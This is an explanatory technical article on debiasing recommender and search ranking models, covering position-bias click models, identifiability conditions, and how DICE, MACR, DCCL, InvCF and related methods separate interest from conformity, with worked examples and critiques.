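The closest worked-out theory comes from search engines, where people click on a result partly because it is relevant and partly because it is near the top. A two-tower model uses one component, or tower, to estimate relevance from the content of a result and another to estimate the effect of its position. In the additive version,

probability of a click = σ(relevance + position effect)

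where σ is the sigmoid function from BPR. The model learns both towers together from clicks, and the search engine then ranks results using the relevance tower alone. A two-branch recommender that ranks by interest works in much the same way.

The two-tower model has the same ambiguity. If a result only ever appears at the top, training can add any amount to the effect of the top position and subtract it from the result's relevance without changing a prediction. Showing results in different positions removes this ambiguity. Suppose a shop always lists bicycle A first and bicycle B second, and their totals of relevance and position effect are 2.0 and 1.0. A's higher total may come from being a better match or only from its position. If the shop sometimes lists A second and its total there is 1.2, first place must be worth 0.8 more than second, and A beats B by only 0.2 when both are in the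 same place.

Relevance can be recovered without showing every item in every position. *Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact condition for models that multiply relevance by the chance that the user notices the result. The condition uses a graph with a dot for each position and a line between two dots whenever the same item has appeared in both positions. Relevance is recoverable, up to a common scale, if and only if the graph is connected, meaning that a path links every dot to every other. For example, three positions are connected if one item has appeared in first and second place and another in second and third. The condition assumes enough clicks to measure each click probability accurately.

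In a simulation with a graph in two disconnected pieces, three standard methods predicted clicks almost perfectly, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. But their relevance estimates had correlations of only 0.58, 0.71 and 0.83 with the true values. After the researchers added a swap that connected the graph, all three correlations were at least 0.98. Accurate click predictions are therefore no evidence that a model has separated the causes correctly.

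The graph is more likely to split into separate pieces as a model accounts for more influences on clicks, because each combination of influences needs its own dot. In TianGong-ST, a large real-world search dataset, combining position with type of result gave 20,704 dots in 2,900 pieces. Where swaps are impractical, Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest merging similar dots, which assumes that users are equally likely to notice a result in each of the merged situations. On a Yahoo search dataset with simulated clicks and 5,000 artificial types of context, merging raised NDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality, only from 0.741 to 0.745.

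*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) extends the result to additive two-tower models and shows that exact swaps are not always necessary. Nearly identical items in different positions can substitute for a single item that moves, provided that the items' recorded characteristics overlap across positions and that relevance changes smoothly, so that similar items have similar relevance. In the paper's simulations, models that used these characteristics recovered the true position effects even when the ranking never changed, whereas a model that learned a separate relevance value for each item needed swaps. The simulated clicks followed the same additive formula as the models, so this is a best case. Overlap also becomes rarer as the number of recorded characteristics grows, because fewer items are alike in all of them.

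### When the model leaves something out

Other researchers had noticed that two-tower models became worse at ranking when they learned from the clicks of a better search engine, which was worrying because companies keep trying to improve their search engines. Hager and colleagues found that the logging policy, the system that ranked the items when the data was collected, has no effect on the model's estimates if the model is identifiable and can describe users' behaviour exactly. But if the model is misspecified, so that it can't describe the behaviour exactly, the policy can make its errors worse.

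Suppose a shop's ranking system puts durable bicycles at the top, and the click model has no information about durability. Customers click on these bicycles more than their recorded characteristics predict. Since most of the unexplained clicks occur at the top, training attributes them to position, and the model underestimates how much people like durable bicycles.

Hager and colleagues reproduced this kind of error by giving the ranking system 136 characteristics of each item and the click model only 100 of them. The less the ranking varied at random, the further the estimated position effects were from the truth. They found a similar problem when a model assumed a straight-line relationship between characteristics and relevance but the true one was curved.

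Inverse propensity weighting, here using the probability that the item appeared in that position, is a partial remedy. In the simulations, it removed the extra error from the logging policy but not the error from the misspecified model, and it didn't help when the ranking never varied. Hager and colleagues recommend fixing the model first. That can conflict with the need for overlap, because adding characteristics makes the model more complete but leaves fewer similar items to compare across positions.

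Another approach works without randomisation. *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (Islam, 2026) predicts each item's position from its characteristics and treats the difference between the actual and predicted positions as a sign of unrecorded influences on the ranking. Including that difference in the click model gave better rankings than existing corrections on three benchmark datasets and one industry dataset. The method's success depends on how well the difference captures the unlogged information that the ranking system used.

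### From position to conformity

A model with one branch for interest and one for conformity can predict clicks very well and still divide them wrongly between the two. To separate them, it needs data on the same item, or very similar items, at different levels of popularity. Music Lab provided this because the same 48 songs had different download counts in different worlds. An ordinary shop has only one sales history for each bicycle, so it has to either compare the bicycle's early sales with its later ones and assume that nothing else changed, or find similar bicycles that happened to sell differently.

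The finding about misspecified models also applies here and may matter more. Good items tend to become popular, so a model with no measure of quality is likely to make its largest errors on popular items. It is likely to attribute the unexplained clicks to conformity, much as the click model attributed clicks on durable bicycles to their position. Its interest scores would then be too low for items that deserve their popularity.

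The main difference is that a platform controls position but not what people know. It can move a bicycle from first place to fifth and hide the sales figure, but it can't make a customer forget having seen the same bicycle all over town. Chen, Liu and colleagues note that even within a search engine, some influences on clicks, such as clicks on other results, may be unsuitable for swapping. A platform could display false counts, as some of the experiments on social influence did, but that would deceive its customers.

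Position is also easy to record, but the log usually doesn't show whether a customer knew what was popular. An analyst can count an item's sales without knowing whether a particular buyer noticed the figure or heard about the item from a friend.

The basic two-tower model gives each position the same effect for all customers and items, but conformity can differ for every combination of customer and item. Chen, Liu and colleagues describe the extreme case where every observation has its own bias. A model can then rate all items as equally relevant, attribute every difference in clicks to bias, and still predict the clicks perfectly. Two-branch models avoid this extreme by representing each customer's and each item's conformity with a short vector, which forces some consistency across choices. But the interest vectors are just as flexible, so a further assumption is needed to determine which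 patterns belong to which branch.

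## How does the original two-branch method, DICE, work?

DICE, short for Disentangling Interest and Conformity with Causal Embedding, decides what belongs in each branch by assuming that people conform more when choosing popular items than when choosing unpopular ones. Under that assumption, someone who passes over a best-selling bicycle and buys an obscure one probably does so out of interest. Zheng and colleagues built the method around choices of this kind.

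### Two vectors for every user and item

Like any two-branch model, DICE gives every user and item an interest vector and a conformity vector, then adds the dot product of the interest vectors to the dot product of the conformity vectors. A bicycle's interest vector represents its characteristics, and its conformity vector represents its popularity. DICE ranks items by the sum, not by the interest part alone.

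DICE describes each person's conformity with a vector, whose entries can cover different kinds of product. Suppose Ana follows the crowd more than Ben does when buying bicycles, but less than he does when buying novels. A single number for each person couldn't represent this, because Ana's would have to be both higher and lower than Ben's. Zheng and colleagues found that DICE ranked items better than models with a single popularity number for each user, each item or both. DICE also has extra training losses that those models lack, so the comparison doesn't show that the vectors caused the improvement.

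### What the choice of an unpopular item reveals

DICE is based on the colliding effect, an idea from causal inference. A collider is an effect with two separate causes, and once the effect has occurred, evidence against one cause is evidence for the other. In their slides on the method, Zheng and colleagues give the example of Bob, who passes an exam although he isn't talented, and so probably worked hard.

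A purchase is a collider of interest and conformity, because either can cause it. Suppose that half of a shop's 100 customers are interested in a certain bicycle, that half follow the crowd, that the two traits are unrelated, and that anyone with either trait buys the bicycle. Of the 75 buyers, 50 (67%) are interested. That includes all 25 buyers who don't follow the crowd, but only half of the 50 who do.

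DICE uses item popularity as a stand-in because the log doesn't record who is conforming. It sorts its training triples into two groups by whether the negative item is less or more popular than the chosen one.

If the negative item is less popular, two inequalities hold:

conformity(chosen) > conformity(negative)

interest(chosen) + conformity(chosen) > interest(negative) + conformity(negative)

The first comes from the assumption about popularity and the second from the user's choice. Neither determines which item interests the user more, because the user could have chosen the item entirely out of conformity.

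If the negative item is more popular, there are three:

conformity(chosen) < conformity(negative)

interest(chosen) + conformity(chosen) > interest(negative) + conformity(negative)

interest(chosen) > interest(negative)

The third follows from the other two by subtraction. The chosen item has the higher total despite its lower conformity, so its lead in interest must be larger than its deficit in conformity. *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* calls these triples the key to separating the two causes. The survey applies the same logic to place visits, with distance instead of popularity. If someone chooses a distant restaurant over a nearby one, convenience can't explain the visit, so interest probably does.

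The second inequality in each group is not guaranteed to hold. BPR treats choices as probabilistic, so people sometimes choose the item with the lower score. The user may also never have seen the negative item, and so never chose between the two. This is less likely when the negative item is a best-seller, so the second group of triples is more reliable in this respect.

### The four losses

DICE turns the inequalities into losses with the BPR formula, −log σ(gap), where the gap is the score that should be higher minus the score that should be lower.

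| Loss | Scores it compares | Triples it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Total of the chosen item against total of the negative item | All |
| Interest | Interest in the chosen item against interest in the negative item | Those with a more popular negative item |
| Conformity | Conformity to the more popular item against conformity to the less popular one | All |

The fourth, the discrepancy loss, discourages the two branches from learning the same thing. Zheng and colleagues tried three versions. The best was distance correlation, which measures whether pairs of vectors that are far apart in one branch also tend to be far apart in the other. The other two push the interest vectors away from the conformity vectors. Vectors can be far apart and still contain the same information, for example if one is a copy of the other with 10 added to every entry, so distance correlation suits the loss's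 purpose better.

The total loss is

L = click + α × (interest + conformity) + β × discrepancy

with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01 in the experiments. The weights are small because predicting clicks is the main task.

Suppose a customer buys a bicycle with an interest score of 0.8 and a conformity score of 0.2, for a total of 1.0. The negative item is a more popular bicycle with an interest score of 0.3 and a conformity score of 0.6, for a total of 0.9.

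| Loss | Gap | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Conformity, with the order reversed | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.513 |
| Click | 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 0.644 |

Without the discrepancy term, the total loss is 0.644 + 0.1 × (0.474 + 0.513) = 0.743.

The slope of each loss shows how strongly training will change the scores. The click loss has a slope of 0.475 in both branches and raises the chosen bicycle's scores relative to the other's. In the interest branch, the interest loss adds 0.038, for a total of 0.513. In the conformity branch, the conformity loss acts in the opposite direction with a slope of 0.040, which leaves 0.435. So this triple still raises the customer's conformity score for the less popular bicycle, although DICE treats her purchase as evidence of interest. The branches separate only because small differences like this add up over many triples.

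The conformity loss depends on which item is more popular, not on which one the customer chose. If she had bought the more popular bicycle, the same two conformity scores would have given the same loss of 0.513. The loss pushes every user's conformity scores towards the popularity ranking, so differences in how strongly people conform have to come mainly from the click loss. The sports enthusiast and the office worker who buy the same best-seller produce the same kind of conformity example, so DICE can only distinguish them through their other purchases.

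### A reversed loss with no lower bound

In the worked triple, the conformity loss swaps the two items so that the more popular one comes first. In their paper, Zheng and colleagues instead keep the original order for triples with a more popular negative item and put a minus sign in front of the BPR loss.

Both versions push the conformity scores in the same direction, but the strength of the push changes differently as the scores separate. In the example, the version with the minus sign gives −0.913 instead of 0.513, and the total loss falls to 0.601. If the popular item's lead in conformity grew from 0.4 to 5, the swapped loss would approach zero and its slope would fall to 0.007, so training would barely change that pair. The loss with the minus sign would be about −5, with a slope of 0.993. The minus-sign version therefore pushes hardest on pairs that are already in the right order and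 barely corrects those that are badly wrong.

It also has no lower bound, and the click loss doesn't provide one, because the lead in interest and the deficit in conformity can grow by the same amount and leave the totals unchanged. In principle, training could reduce the total loss forever by widening both gaps.

The swapped version is the natural way to write the inequality as a loss, and the minus sign may just be shorthand for it. The README of the released code, tsinghua-fib-lab's *DICE*, covers how to run the experiments but not the form of this loss. A separate implementation, Ant Group's *Source code for openasce.extension.debias.dice* (2023), doesn't settle the question either, because it has no reversed loss. It labels each training example as either interest or conformity and trains the matching branch to predict whether the user clicked, so anyone who uses this code trains a somewhat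 different model from the one in the paper.

### Sampling with a margin

The assumption that people conform more to the more popular item is unreliable when two bicycles have 1,000 and 1,010 sales, and safer when they have 1,000 and 5,000. DICE therefore draws negative items whose popularity differs from the chosen item's by more than a set margin. With a margin of 400 in both directions, a chosen bicycle with 1,000 sales gets negative items with more than 1,400 sales or fewer than 600.

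After each epoch, or full pass through the training data, DICE multiplies both the margin and α, the weight of the interest and conformity losses, by 0.9. This is a form of curriculum learning, in which a model starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones. Early on, the popularity gaps are wide and the interest and conformity losses have the most weight. Their weight falls as the gaps narrow and the inequalities become less reliable. In the slides by Zheng and colleagues, β also decays, but the paper keeps it constant.

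After 10 epochs, the margin has shrunk from 400 to about 139 and α has fallen from 0.1 to 0.035. After 20 epochs, α is 0.012 and the model is learning almost entirely from the click loss. That loss depends only on the sum of the two branches, so it provides no signal for separating them. Any separation therefore comes mostly from the early epochs, and later training can do little to correct errors in it.

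Zheng and colleagues compared this schedule with fixed values of α. The schedule gave better rankings at every starting value they tried and was less sensitive to that value. With fixed values, accuracy fell when α was large.

### Where the improvement comes from

The most informative experiments are the ablations, in which Zheng and colleagues removed or replaced one part of DICE at a time. They used the MovieLens-10M film ratings and counted a five-star rating as a choice and anything lower as no choice. The more popular a film was, the less likely they were to sample its records for the test set, so popular films dominate the test set much less than they dominate most of the training data.

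The first ablation replaced margin sampling with random sampling of negative items. The table also includes plain matrix factorisation, the backbone to which DICE was added.

| Model | Recall@20 | NDCG@20 | Recall@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain matrix factorisation | 0.1286 | 0.0846 | 0.2346 |
| DICE with random sampling | 0.1274 | 0.0843 | 0.2306 |
| DICE with margin sampling | 0.1634 | 0.1084 | 0.2872 |

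When DICE samples negative items at random, it does no better than the plain model. Its two sets of vectors and three additional losses don't improve results by themselves, so the entire gain depends on how it picks those items.

Zheng and colleagues attribute this to more reliable inequalities. They may be right, but margin sampling could also help for a reason unrelated to separating interest from conformity. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Unbalanced Interactions* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2022) traces popularity bias to BPR raising a popular item's score far more often than it lowers it.

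The imbalance can be large. The dataset has about 960,000 training interactions and 4,819 films. If training draws one negative film at random for each interaction, the average film is the negative item about 200 times per epoch, while a film with 5,000 interactions is the chosen item 5,000 times. A sampler that favours more popular negative items could correct much of this imbalance. It would lower the scores of popular films, which is an advantage on a test set where popular films are scarcer. The ablations don't test this explanation because they don't include plain matrix factorisation with margin sampling.

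The second ablation removed the conformity loss, which hardly changed accuracy but did change how the conformity vectors were arranged. In the full model, films of similar popularity lie close together in the conformity branch, in layers from unpopular to popular. Without the conformity loss, the layers overlap and there are more outliers. So the loss organises the conformity branch by popularity, but the rankings don't depend on that organisation.

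DICE ranks items by the sum of its two branches, so the ranking can be good even if the branches separate interest from conformity poorly. The improvement in Recall@20 is therefore evidence that DICE handles a shift in popularity better, but only very weak evidence that its interest branch captures interest.

The results of Ren and colleagues also suggest that the gain doesn't require two branches. They trained a single-vector model, scaled each user's vector to the same length during training, and corrected the vectors afterwards. The correction removes part of each item vector along the average direction of popular items, and makes a similar change to user vectors. On the same MovieLens test, the model reached a Recall@20 of 0.173, compared with 0.163 for DICE, and took 51 seconds per epoch instead of 124. They chose the strength of the correction using validation data with the same even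 spread of popularity as the test data, which made it somewhat easier for the method to adapt to the shift.

The ablation of the discrepancy loss is less useful because it compares versions of the loss but doesn't show how much worse the model would perform without any. Distance correlation gave results about 2% better than the two faster versions, but took about 100 seconds per epoch instead of 44.

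### Popularity as a stand-in for conformity

DICE's central assumption is that conformity pushes every user towards the more popular of two items. Users can differ in how strongly they follow the crowd, but the method doesn't allow for users who are put off by popularity. A customer who avoids best-sellers because they are best-sellers will often choose an obscure bicycle over a popular one, and DICE will wrongly attribute each of those choices to interest in the obscure bicycle.

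DICE also treats conformity to a few friends as interest. When someone buys a rare bicycle to match their friends', most of the negative items will be more popular than the bicycle, so DICE includes the purchase in the interest loss.

DICE also makes the opposite mistake, because it counts an item's popularity over the whole dataset, regardless of when each purchase happened. It uses the same popularity figure for the first purchase of a future best-seller as for the ten-thousandth, so it treats both as choices of a popular item, even though the first buyer had no crowd to follow.

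Popularity may also be a poor guide to conformity in MovieLens five-star ratings, because people usually rate a film after watching it. In Music Lab, visible download counts changed which songs people played much more than how they rated them. If films are similar, conformity may have influenced which films people watched more than which ones they gave five stars.

### Interest in popular items

The interest loss uses only triples in which the negative item is more popular than the chosen one, so it provides no training signal when a user prefers a popular item to a less popular one. For example, a sports enthusiast who buys the best-selling bicycle for its tyres may have a strong interest in it, but the interest loss can't include that purchase as the chosen item because no other bicycle is more popular.

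The best-seller enters the interest loss only as a negative item, when someone has chosen something else. That loss can therefore lower interest in the best-seller relative to other items but never raise it. Only the click loss can raise it, which also raises conformity. Items just below the top have nearly the same problem because few items are more popular than they are, and a wide margin makes it worse by ruling those out.

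Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangled Causal Embedding With Contrastive Learning For Recommender System*, make a different criticism of the division into two groups, arguing that it may introduce noise and leave too little data for learning each cause. Their method uses every interaction to learn interest but gives popular items less weight. They acknowledge that this still represents interest poorly when people choose popular items because they like them. DICE discounts such choices more heavily, leaving them out of the interest loss unless the negative item is even more popular.

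A more basic problem is that the inequalities set no upper limit on conformity. Suppose the earlier customer, whose score is 5 for a hit and 3 for a niche item, chooses the hit, and that the niche item's score is all interest. If the hit's score is 1 for interest and 4 for conformity, the conformity loss is 0.018. If it is 4 for interest and 1 for conformity, the loss is 0.313. Both splits predict her choice equally well, but training with DICE's losses favours the first, in which she likes the niche item more than the hit, even though nothing in her behaviour supports that conclusion.

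The same thing happens across the whole dataset. In any trained model, we could raise each item's conformity score by an amount that grows with its popularity and lower its interest score by the same amount. The total scores, and therefore the click loss, would stay the same. The conformity loss would fall because popular items would have a bigger lead in conformity. The interest loss would also fall because the more popular items in its triples would have lower interest scores. If only these three losses mattered, training would keep moving credit for popular items from interest to conformity.

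In practice, several things limit this. The weight α shrinks, training stops after a finite number of epochs, and distance correlation penalises a model in which both branches contain information about popularity. But none of these limits depends on how much people conform. When Zheng and colleagues ranked films by the interest branch alone, the recommendations barely overlapped with a list of the most popular films. That could mean the branch is free of conformity, or that it scores films lower for being popular.

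### No separate place for quality

DICE's score has only two parts, so the effect of an item's quality has to go into one of them. Good items tend to be popular, and the losses move whatever popular items have in common towards the conformity branch, although the interest branch could in principle represent quality as a characteristic that all users value.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil*, tested whether popularity contains information about quality. They sorted the items in several datasets into 30 groups by popularity and calculated each group's average rating. In many of the datasets, including a large set of film ratings from the Chinese site Douban, more popular items had higher ratings. In a considerable share of the others, the relationship was weak or negative. Social influence can affect ratings too, but the pattern is hard to explain if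 popularity reflects only conformity. Because the relationship varies between datasets, a rule that treats popularity as conformity will discard more evidence of quality on some platforms than on others.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that clicks can have other causes and say the method could include more of them. Adding a branch for quality would be easy, but training it would require a set of choices that quality explains and conformity doesn't. Popularity can't identify those choices, because quality and conformity both increase an item's sales.

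## How do later two-branch methods divide the signal?

The designer of a two-branch model has to decide what trains each branch, what keeps the branches apart, and which branch or branches rank the items. DICE trains its branches on which of two items is more popular, keeps them apart with a penalty on distance correlation, and ranks items by the sum of the two branches' scores. Later methods have changed each of these choices. Most still use popularity to stand in for conformity, but they fail in different ways.

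### Subtracting what popularity alone predicts

A recommender could learn how much of each prediction comes from popularity and then take that part away. Wei, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Reasoning for Eliminating Popularity Bias in Recommender System*, do this with a method called MACR. Its backbone is an ordinary recommender, which gives each user and item a matching score. Beside it are two small neural networks, one that reads only the item's vector and one that reads only the user's. A sigmoid turns each network's output into a factor between 0 and 1, and the model multiplies the three parts:

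predicted score = match × item factor × user factor

Three losses train the model. They compare the recorded clicks with the full product, the item factor alone, and the user factor alone, respectively. The network for the item factor receives only the item as input, so the most it can learn is how often people choose that item, and the factor follows popularity. Likewise, the user factor follows how often the user clicks on anything.

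Wei and colleagues treat the user factor as a measure of conformity. They found that it rose with a user's number of interactions, and took this as a sign that the model had captured conformity. But a keen cyclist who buys dozens of obscure parts would also get a high user factor, because nothing in the training separates her from someone who buys dozens of best-sellers. Wei and colleagues themselves mention that someone might also click a lot because they have broad taste.

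The subtraction takes place when the system makes recommendations. Wei and colleagues ask what the model would predict if it knew the item and the user but not how well they matched. To find out, they replace the match with a constant, c, and subtract the result from the original prediction:

ranking score = (match × item factor × user factor) − (c × item factor × user factor)

= (match − c) × item factor × user factor

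Suppose a customer with a user factor of 0.8 is choosing among three bicycles:

| Bicycle | Match | Item factor | Score with c = 0 | Score with c = 1 | Score with c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-seller | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.44 | 0.72 | −1.44 |
| Niche model | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| Obscure model | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.00 | −0.24 |

If nothing is subtracted, the best-seller comes first although the niche model suits the customer better. Setting c to 1 corrects this. When c is 4, every match is below c, so a larger item factor makes the score more negative. The obscure bicycle then comes first, although its match is the worst of the three.

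Because MACR multiplies its parts, subtracting the popularity term leaves the item factor in place, whereas it would cancel popularity completely if the parts were added. The item factor raises the ranking of popular items whose match is above c and lowers the ranking of those whose match is below it. As c grows, the ranking approaches the reverse of the popularity ranking.

In the derivation, c is the matching score of an average user and an average item, but in practice Wei and colleagues tune it. On a news-reading dataset, MACR did best with c near 29 when it was built on LightGCN, a model that spreads information between connected users and items. The best value depends on how popularity differs between the training and test data, so it isn't an estimate of how much people conform.

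In the formula, the user factor multiplies every score in a user's list by the same positive number, so it can't change the order of their recommendations. Wei and colleagues say the correction is larger for users with a high factor, which is true of the scores but not of the ranking. The user branch can affect recommendations only indirectly, by changing what the other parts learn in training.

Popularity affects the match in MACR too. The item network has to predict popularity from the item's vector, so the vector must contain information about popularity. The backbone uses the same vector to calculate the match. Lu, Luo and Wu (2025), in *Alleviating Dual Biases in Recommendation (Student Abstract)*, call this the indirect effect of popularity and try to remove it along with the direct effect that MACR subtracts.

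DCR splits each user's and each item's vector into a biased part and an unbiased part. It trains an item's biased part to predict the item's popularity and a user's biased part to predict that user's conformity. It also minimises the mutual information between the biased and unbiased parts, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other and is zero only if the two are independent.

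At recommendation time, DCR divides the item's biased part by e^popularity and the user's by e^conformity. A popularity of 1 leaves 37% of the biased part, and a popularity of 0 leaves all of it. DCR calculates the match from these reduced vectors, multiplies it by an item factor and a user factor as MACR does, and then subtracts

λ × popularity × conformity

where λ is a setting to tune. Unlike MACR's correction, this one can reorder items differently for different people. With λ at 1, an item with a popularity of 1 loses 0.2 points for a customer whose conformity is 0.2, and 0.8 points for one whose conformity is 0.8.

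This kind of correction is only as accurate as its conformity values. Lu and colleagues calculate them from the training set, but their two-page abstract doesn't give the formula, which must rely on some proxy for conformity. If the proxy is the user's activity, as in MACR, DCR will penalise popular items most for the customers who buy the most.

### Weighting purchases instead of sorting them

DICE sorts its training triples into two groups and learns interest from only one of them. Zhao and colleagues objected to this hard division and trained both branches of their method, DCCL, on every purchase. They intended purchases of popular items to count for less in the interest branch and more in the conformity branch.

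DCCL uses contrastive learning, which trains a model to pick out the right match from a group of candidates. The model processes purchases in small batches, and the items that other users in the batch chose serve as negative items. For each purchase, the interest branch assigns the chosen item a probability:

p = e^(score of chosen item) / sum of e^(score) over the chosen item and the negative items

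The interest loss, as printed in the paper, is −log(w × p), where the weight w is e^−popularity. Popularity is scaled so that it is close to 1 for the most popular items, which gives purchases of those items a weight of about 0.37. Zhao and colleagues chose this formula to keep the weight above zero, because people sometimes choose popular items out of interest. The conformity loss has the same form, with a weight of 1 − e^−popularity.

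But a weight inside a logarithm does not act as a weight:

−log(w × p) = −log w − log p

slope of −log(w × p) = slope of −log p

The second line follows because w depends only on recorded counts, which training can't change. Suppose the model gives p = 0.5 to two purchases, one of a best-seller with a popularity of 1 and one of an obscure bicycle with a popularity of 0.05. The losses are 1.69 and 0.74, but their slopes are the same, so both purchases change the interest branch equally. If the weight were in front of the logarithm instead, the best-seller's purchase would have about 39% of the influence of the bicycle's.

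In the formulas Zhao and colleagues print, the two branches still differ in one way, because only the conformity loss excludes negative items that are more popular than the chosen one. The two losses count equally in the total. Without this filter, they would also have identical slopes, and swapping the branches would not affect training.

The filter in DCCL may give the conformity branch a strong popularity signal even if the weights have no effect. A bicycle that sells 100 times as much as another is the chosen item about 100 times as often. In the interest loss, it is also a negative item about 100 times as often, because the negative items come from other customers' purchases. Its popularity alone therefore does little to raise its interest score. In the conformity loss, the filter removes the best-seller from the negative items of nearly every other purchase, so training often raises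 its conformity score and rarely lowers it.

The misplaced weight may only be a mistake in the paper. Zhao and colleagues describe the weight as changing how much each purchase contributes, which fits a weight outside the logarithm. According to the README of the released code, somestudies' *DCCL*, this code produced the offline experiments, but the README doesn't give the form of the loss. The printed formula therefore doesn't prove that the actual system ignored its weights.

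DCCL has no penalty to keep its branches apart. The paper also doesn't give a separate formula for making recommendations, but its argument implies that both branches contribute to them. In its opening example, a girl who mainly likes romantic films also wants to see *The Avengers* to find out why everyone is talking about it. Zhao and colleagues consider this a need that a recommender should serve.

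A recent industrial system makes a much harder division than DICE does. *DRanker* (2026), which describes the ranking model for the Disney+ homepage, sets a popularity threshold and gives each training example two labels:

| What happened | Popularity label | Relevance label |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer watched a popular title | 1 | 0 |
| The viewer watched an unpopular title | 0 | 1 |
| The viewer did not watch the title | 0 | 0 |

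The scheme is easy to run because it needs only existing viewing counts, one threshold and two loss weights. Its reasoning resembles DICE's, in that someone who watches an obscure title probably does so out of interest. But the labels also imply that nobody watches a hit out of interest. A fan who watches a popular series gets the same relevance label as a viewer who ignored it. A model that learned these labels perfectly would give every popular title zero relevance for every viewer. Two titles just either side of the threshold would also get opposite labels for the same behaviour. The approach discards the popularity component when recommending, so that component can't restore the interest that the labels assigned to it.

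### Swapping popularity

The methods described so far infer the effect of popularity from the items people chose. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Collaborative Filtering to Popularity Distribution Shift*, instead change the popularity information inside the model and require its prediction to stay the same. They want recommendations to stay accurate when popularity changes unpredictably, such as with a new season or fashion.

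InvCF has a preference encoder and a popularity encoder. The preference encoder is an ordinary backbone that learns a vector for each user and item. The popularity encoder receives only the user's and the item's counts of past interactions. All bicycles with 1,000 sales therefore share one popularity vector, and the popularity branch can't learn anything about their tyres or frames. DICE doesn't guarantee this, because its conformity vectors can differ between equally popular items.

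The restriction also makes the popularity branch less personal. Two customers who have each bought 20 items get the same popularity vector, even if one prefers popular items and the other avoids them. The restriction keeps preference out of the popularity branch, but popularity can still enter the preference branch, because the preference encoder receives the item's identity and can learn that the item is popular. InvCF needs two more steps to prevent this.

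As one step in training, InvCF keeps an item's preference vector but swaps its popularity vector for another item's, and still requires the model to pick out the item the user chose. It does the same with users' popularity vectors. If the model has been relying on popularity, its predictions will fail after the swap, and training will correct it.

The direction of that correction depends on why the person made the choice. In a simplified version that just adds the two scores, suppose a customer buys a best-seller instead of a rival bicycle:

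| Bicycle | Preference score | Popularity score | Total | Total after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-seller (bought) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Rival | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Before the swap, the model correctly ranks the best-seller first. The swap gives the best-seller the popularity vector of an obscure bicycle, with a score of 0, and the model now ranks the rival above it. To correct this, training raises the customer's preference score for the best-seller. This is right for the sports enthusiast, who would have bought it anyway, but wrong for the office worker, whose purchase depended on the sales figure, because the model then treats a conformist choice as a preference.

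The other step penalises distance correlation between the preference and popularity vectors, which reduces the information about popularity in the preference branch. For the office worker's purchase, the two steps have opposite effects, and the result depends on their relative weights. InvCF then ranks items using only the preference branch.

### Habits, friends and sessions

Some designers have modelled a cause of clicks other than popularity. In *OrDA*, Zhang, Li and Xu (2026) set out to separate interest from habit on the homepage of Zhima, a service of the Chinese company Ant Group. Regular users often tap the same part of the page out of routine, whatever it contains. Habit is not conformity, but it poses the same problem, because click data don't show whether either one caused a click.

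OrDA has a habit tower, which receives only information about the user, and an interest tower, which also receives information about the content and the user's history with it. The model adds their outputs to predict a click. An additional loss trains the habit tower to predict clicks on its own, and a penalty pushes the two towers' vectors to be perpendicular. At recommendation time, OrDA sets the habit output to zero and ranks content by the interest tower's output.

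That last step should not change anyone's ranking. If habit depends only on the user, it adds the same amount to every item in that user's list, much as MACR's user factor multiplies every item's score by the same number. But Zhang and colleagues report that ranking by the full sum lowered their per-user accuracy score by 2.7%. The information about each user may have changed between visits, making the habit output vary over time, or the two versions may have differed in some other way. The branch for the unwanted cause can directly correct one person's ranking only if it gives different items different scores.

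Data on friendships can provide a signal that differs by both user and item. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) combine purchase or rating histories with records of who is friends with whom in *Causal disentanglement for regulating social influence bias in social recommendation*. Their method, CDRSB, learns one vector for each user and each item from this data, then passes each vector through two separate networks to get an interest vector and a social influence vector. It then minimises the mutual information between these two vectors.

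No loss tells either network which cause to represent. The difference between them comes from how CDRSB combines their outputs:

final vector = interest vector + α × social influence vector

If none of the user's friends has chosen the item, α is zero and only the user's interest counts. Otherwise, α is the average similarity between the item's influence vector and the interest vectors of items the user chose before. Suppose a user loves classical music but her friends mostly listen to pop. If a friend has played a new symphony whose similarities to her earlier choices are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, α is 0.8 and the friend's influence gets a large weight. If a friend has played a pop song with an average similarity of 0.1, the friend's influence gets little weight.

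Wang and colleagues designed this rule because friends often recommend good things, so removing all social influence would discard useful information. Their tests give some support to weighting social influence selectively. On all four datasets, rating errors were larger with the influence vectors at full weight than without them, and smallest with the similarity weights.

CDRSB can detect influence from a small group, which methods based on overall popularity miss. But it treats any item that a friend has chosen as the friend's recommendation, although the user may not know about the friend's choice. Friends also tend to have similar tastes, so the influence branch will receive some choices that the user would have made alone. When no friend has chosen an item, the method attributes the choice entirely to interest, even if the item is a best-seller whose sales figure is displayed. Wang and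 colleagues also describe SIDR, which has separate branches for interest, item popularity and social influence.

In session-based recommendation, a system predicts the next item from only a short run of an anonymous visitor's clicks. *Disentangling interest and conformity for eliminating popularity bias in session-based recommendation* (2023) adapts the two-branch approach to this setting. One set of encoders extracts interest from the session, another extracts conformity, a discrepancy loss separates them, and a final module combines them. The conformity branch has to estimate from a few clicks how far the visitor follows the crowd. If all of those clicks are on best-sellers, a conformist and a visitor with mainstream tastes look the same.

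The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What trains the branches | What keeps them apart | What ranks the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | Which of two items is more popular | Distance correlation penalty | Sum of both branches |
| MACR | Clicks predicted from the item alone and the user alone | Separate networks, no penalty | Match minus c, multiplied by the item and user factors |
| DCR | Values for popularity and conformity | Mutual information penalty | Both parts, with the biased part reduced and a popularity term subtracted |
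| DCCL | All purchases, with popularity weights and a filter on negative items | No penalty | Apparently both branches |
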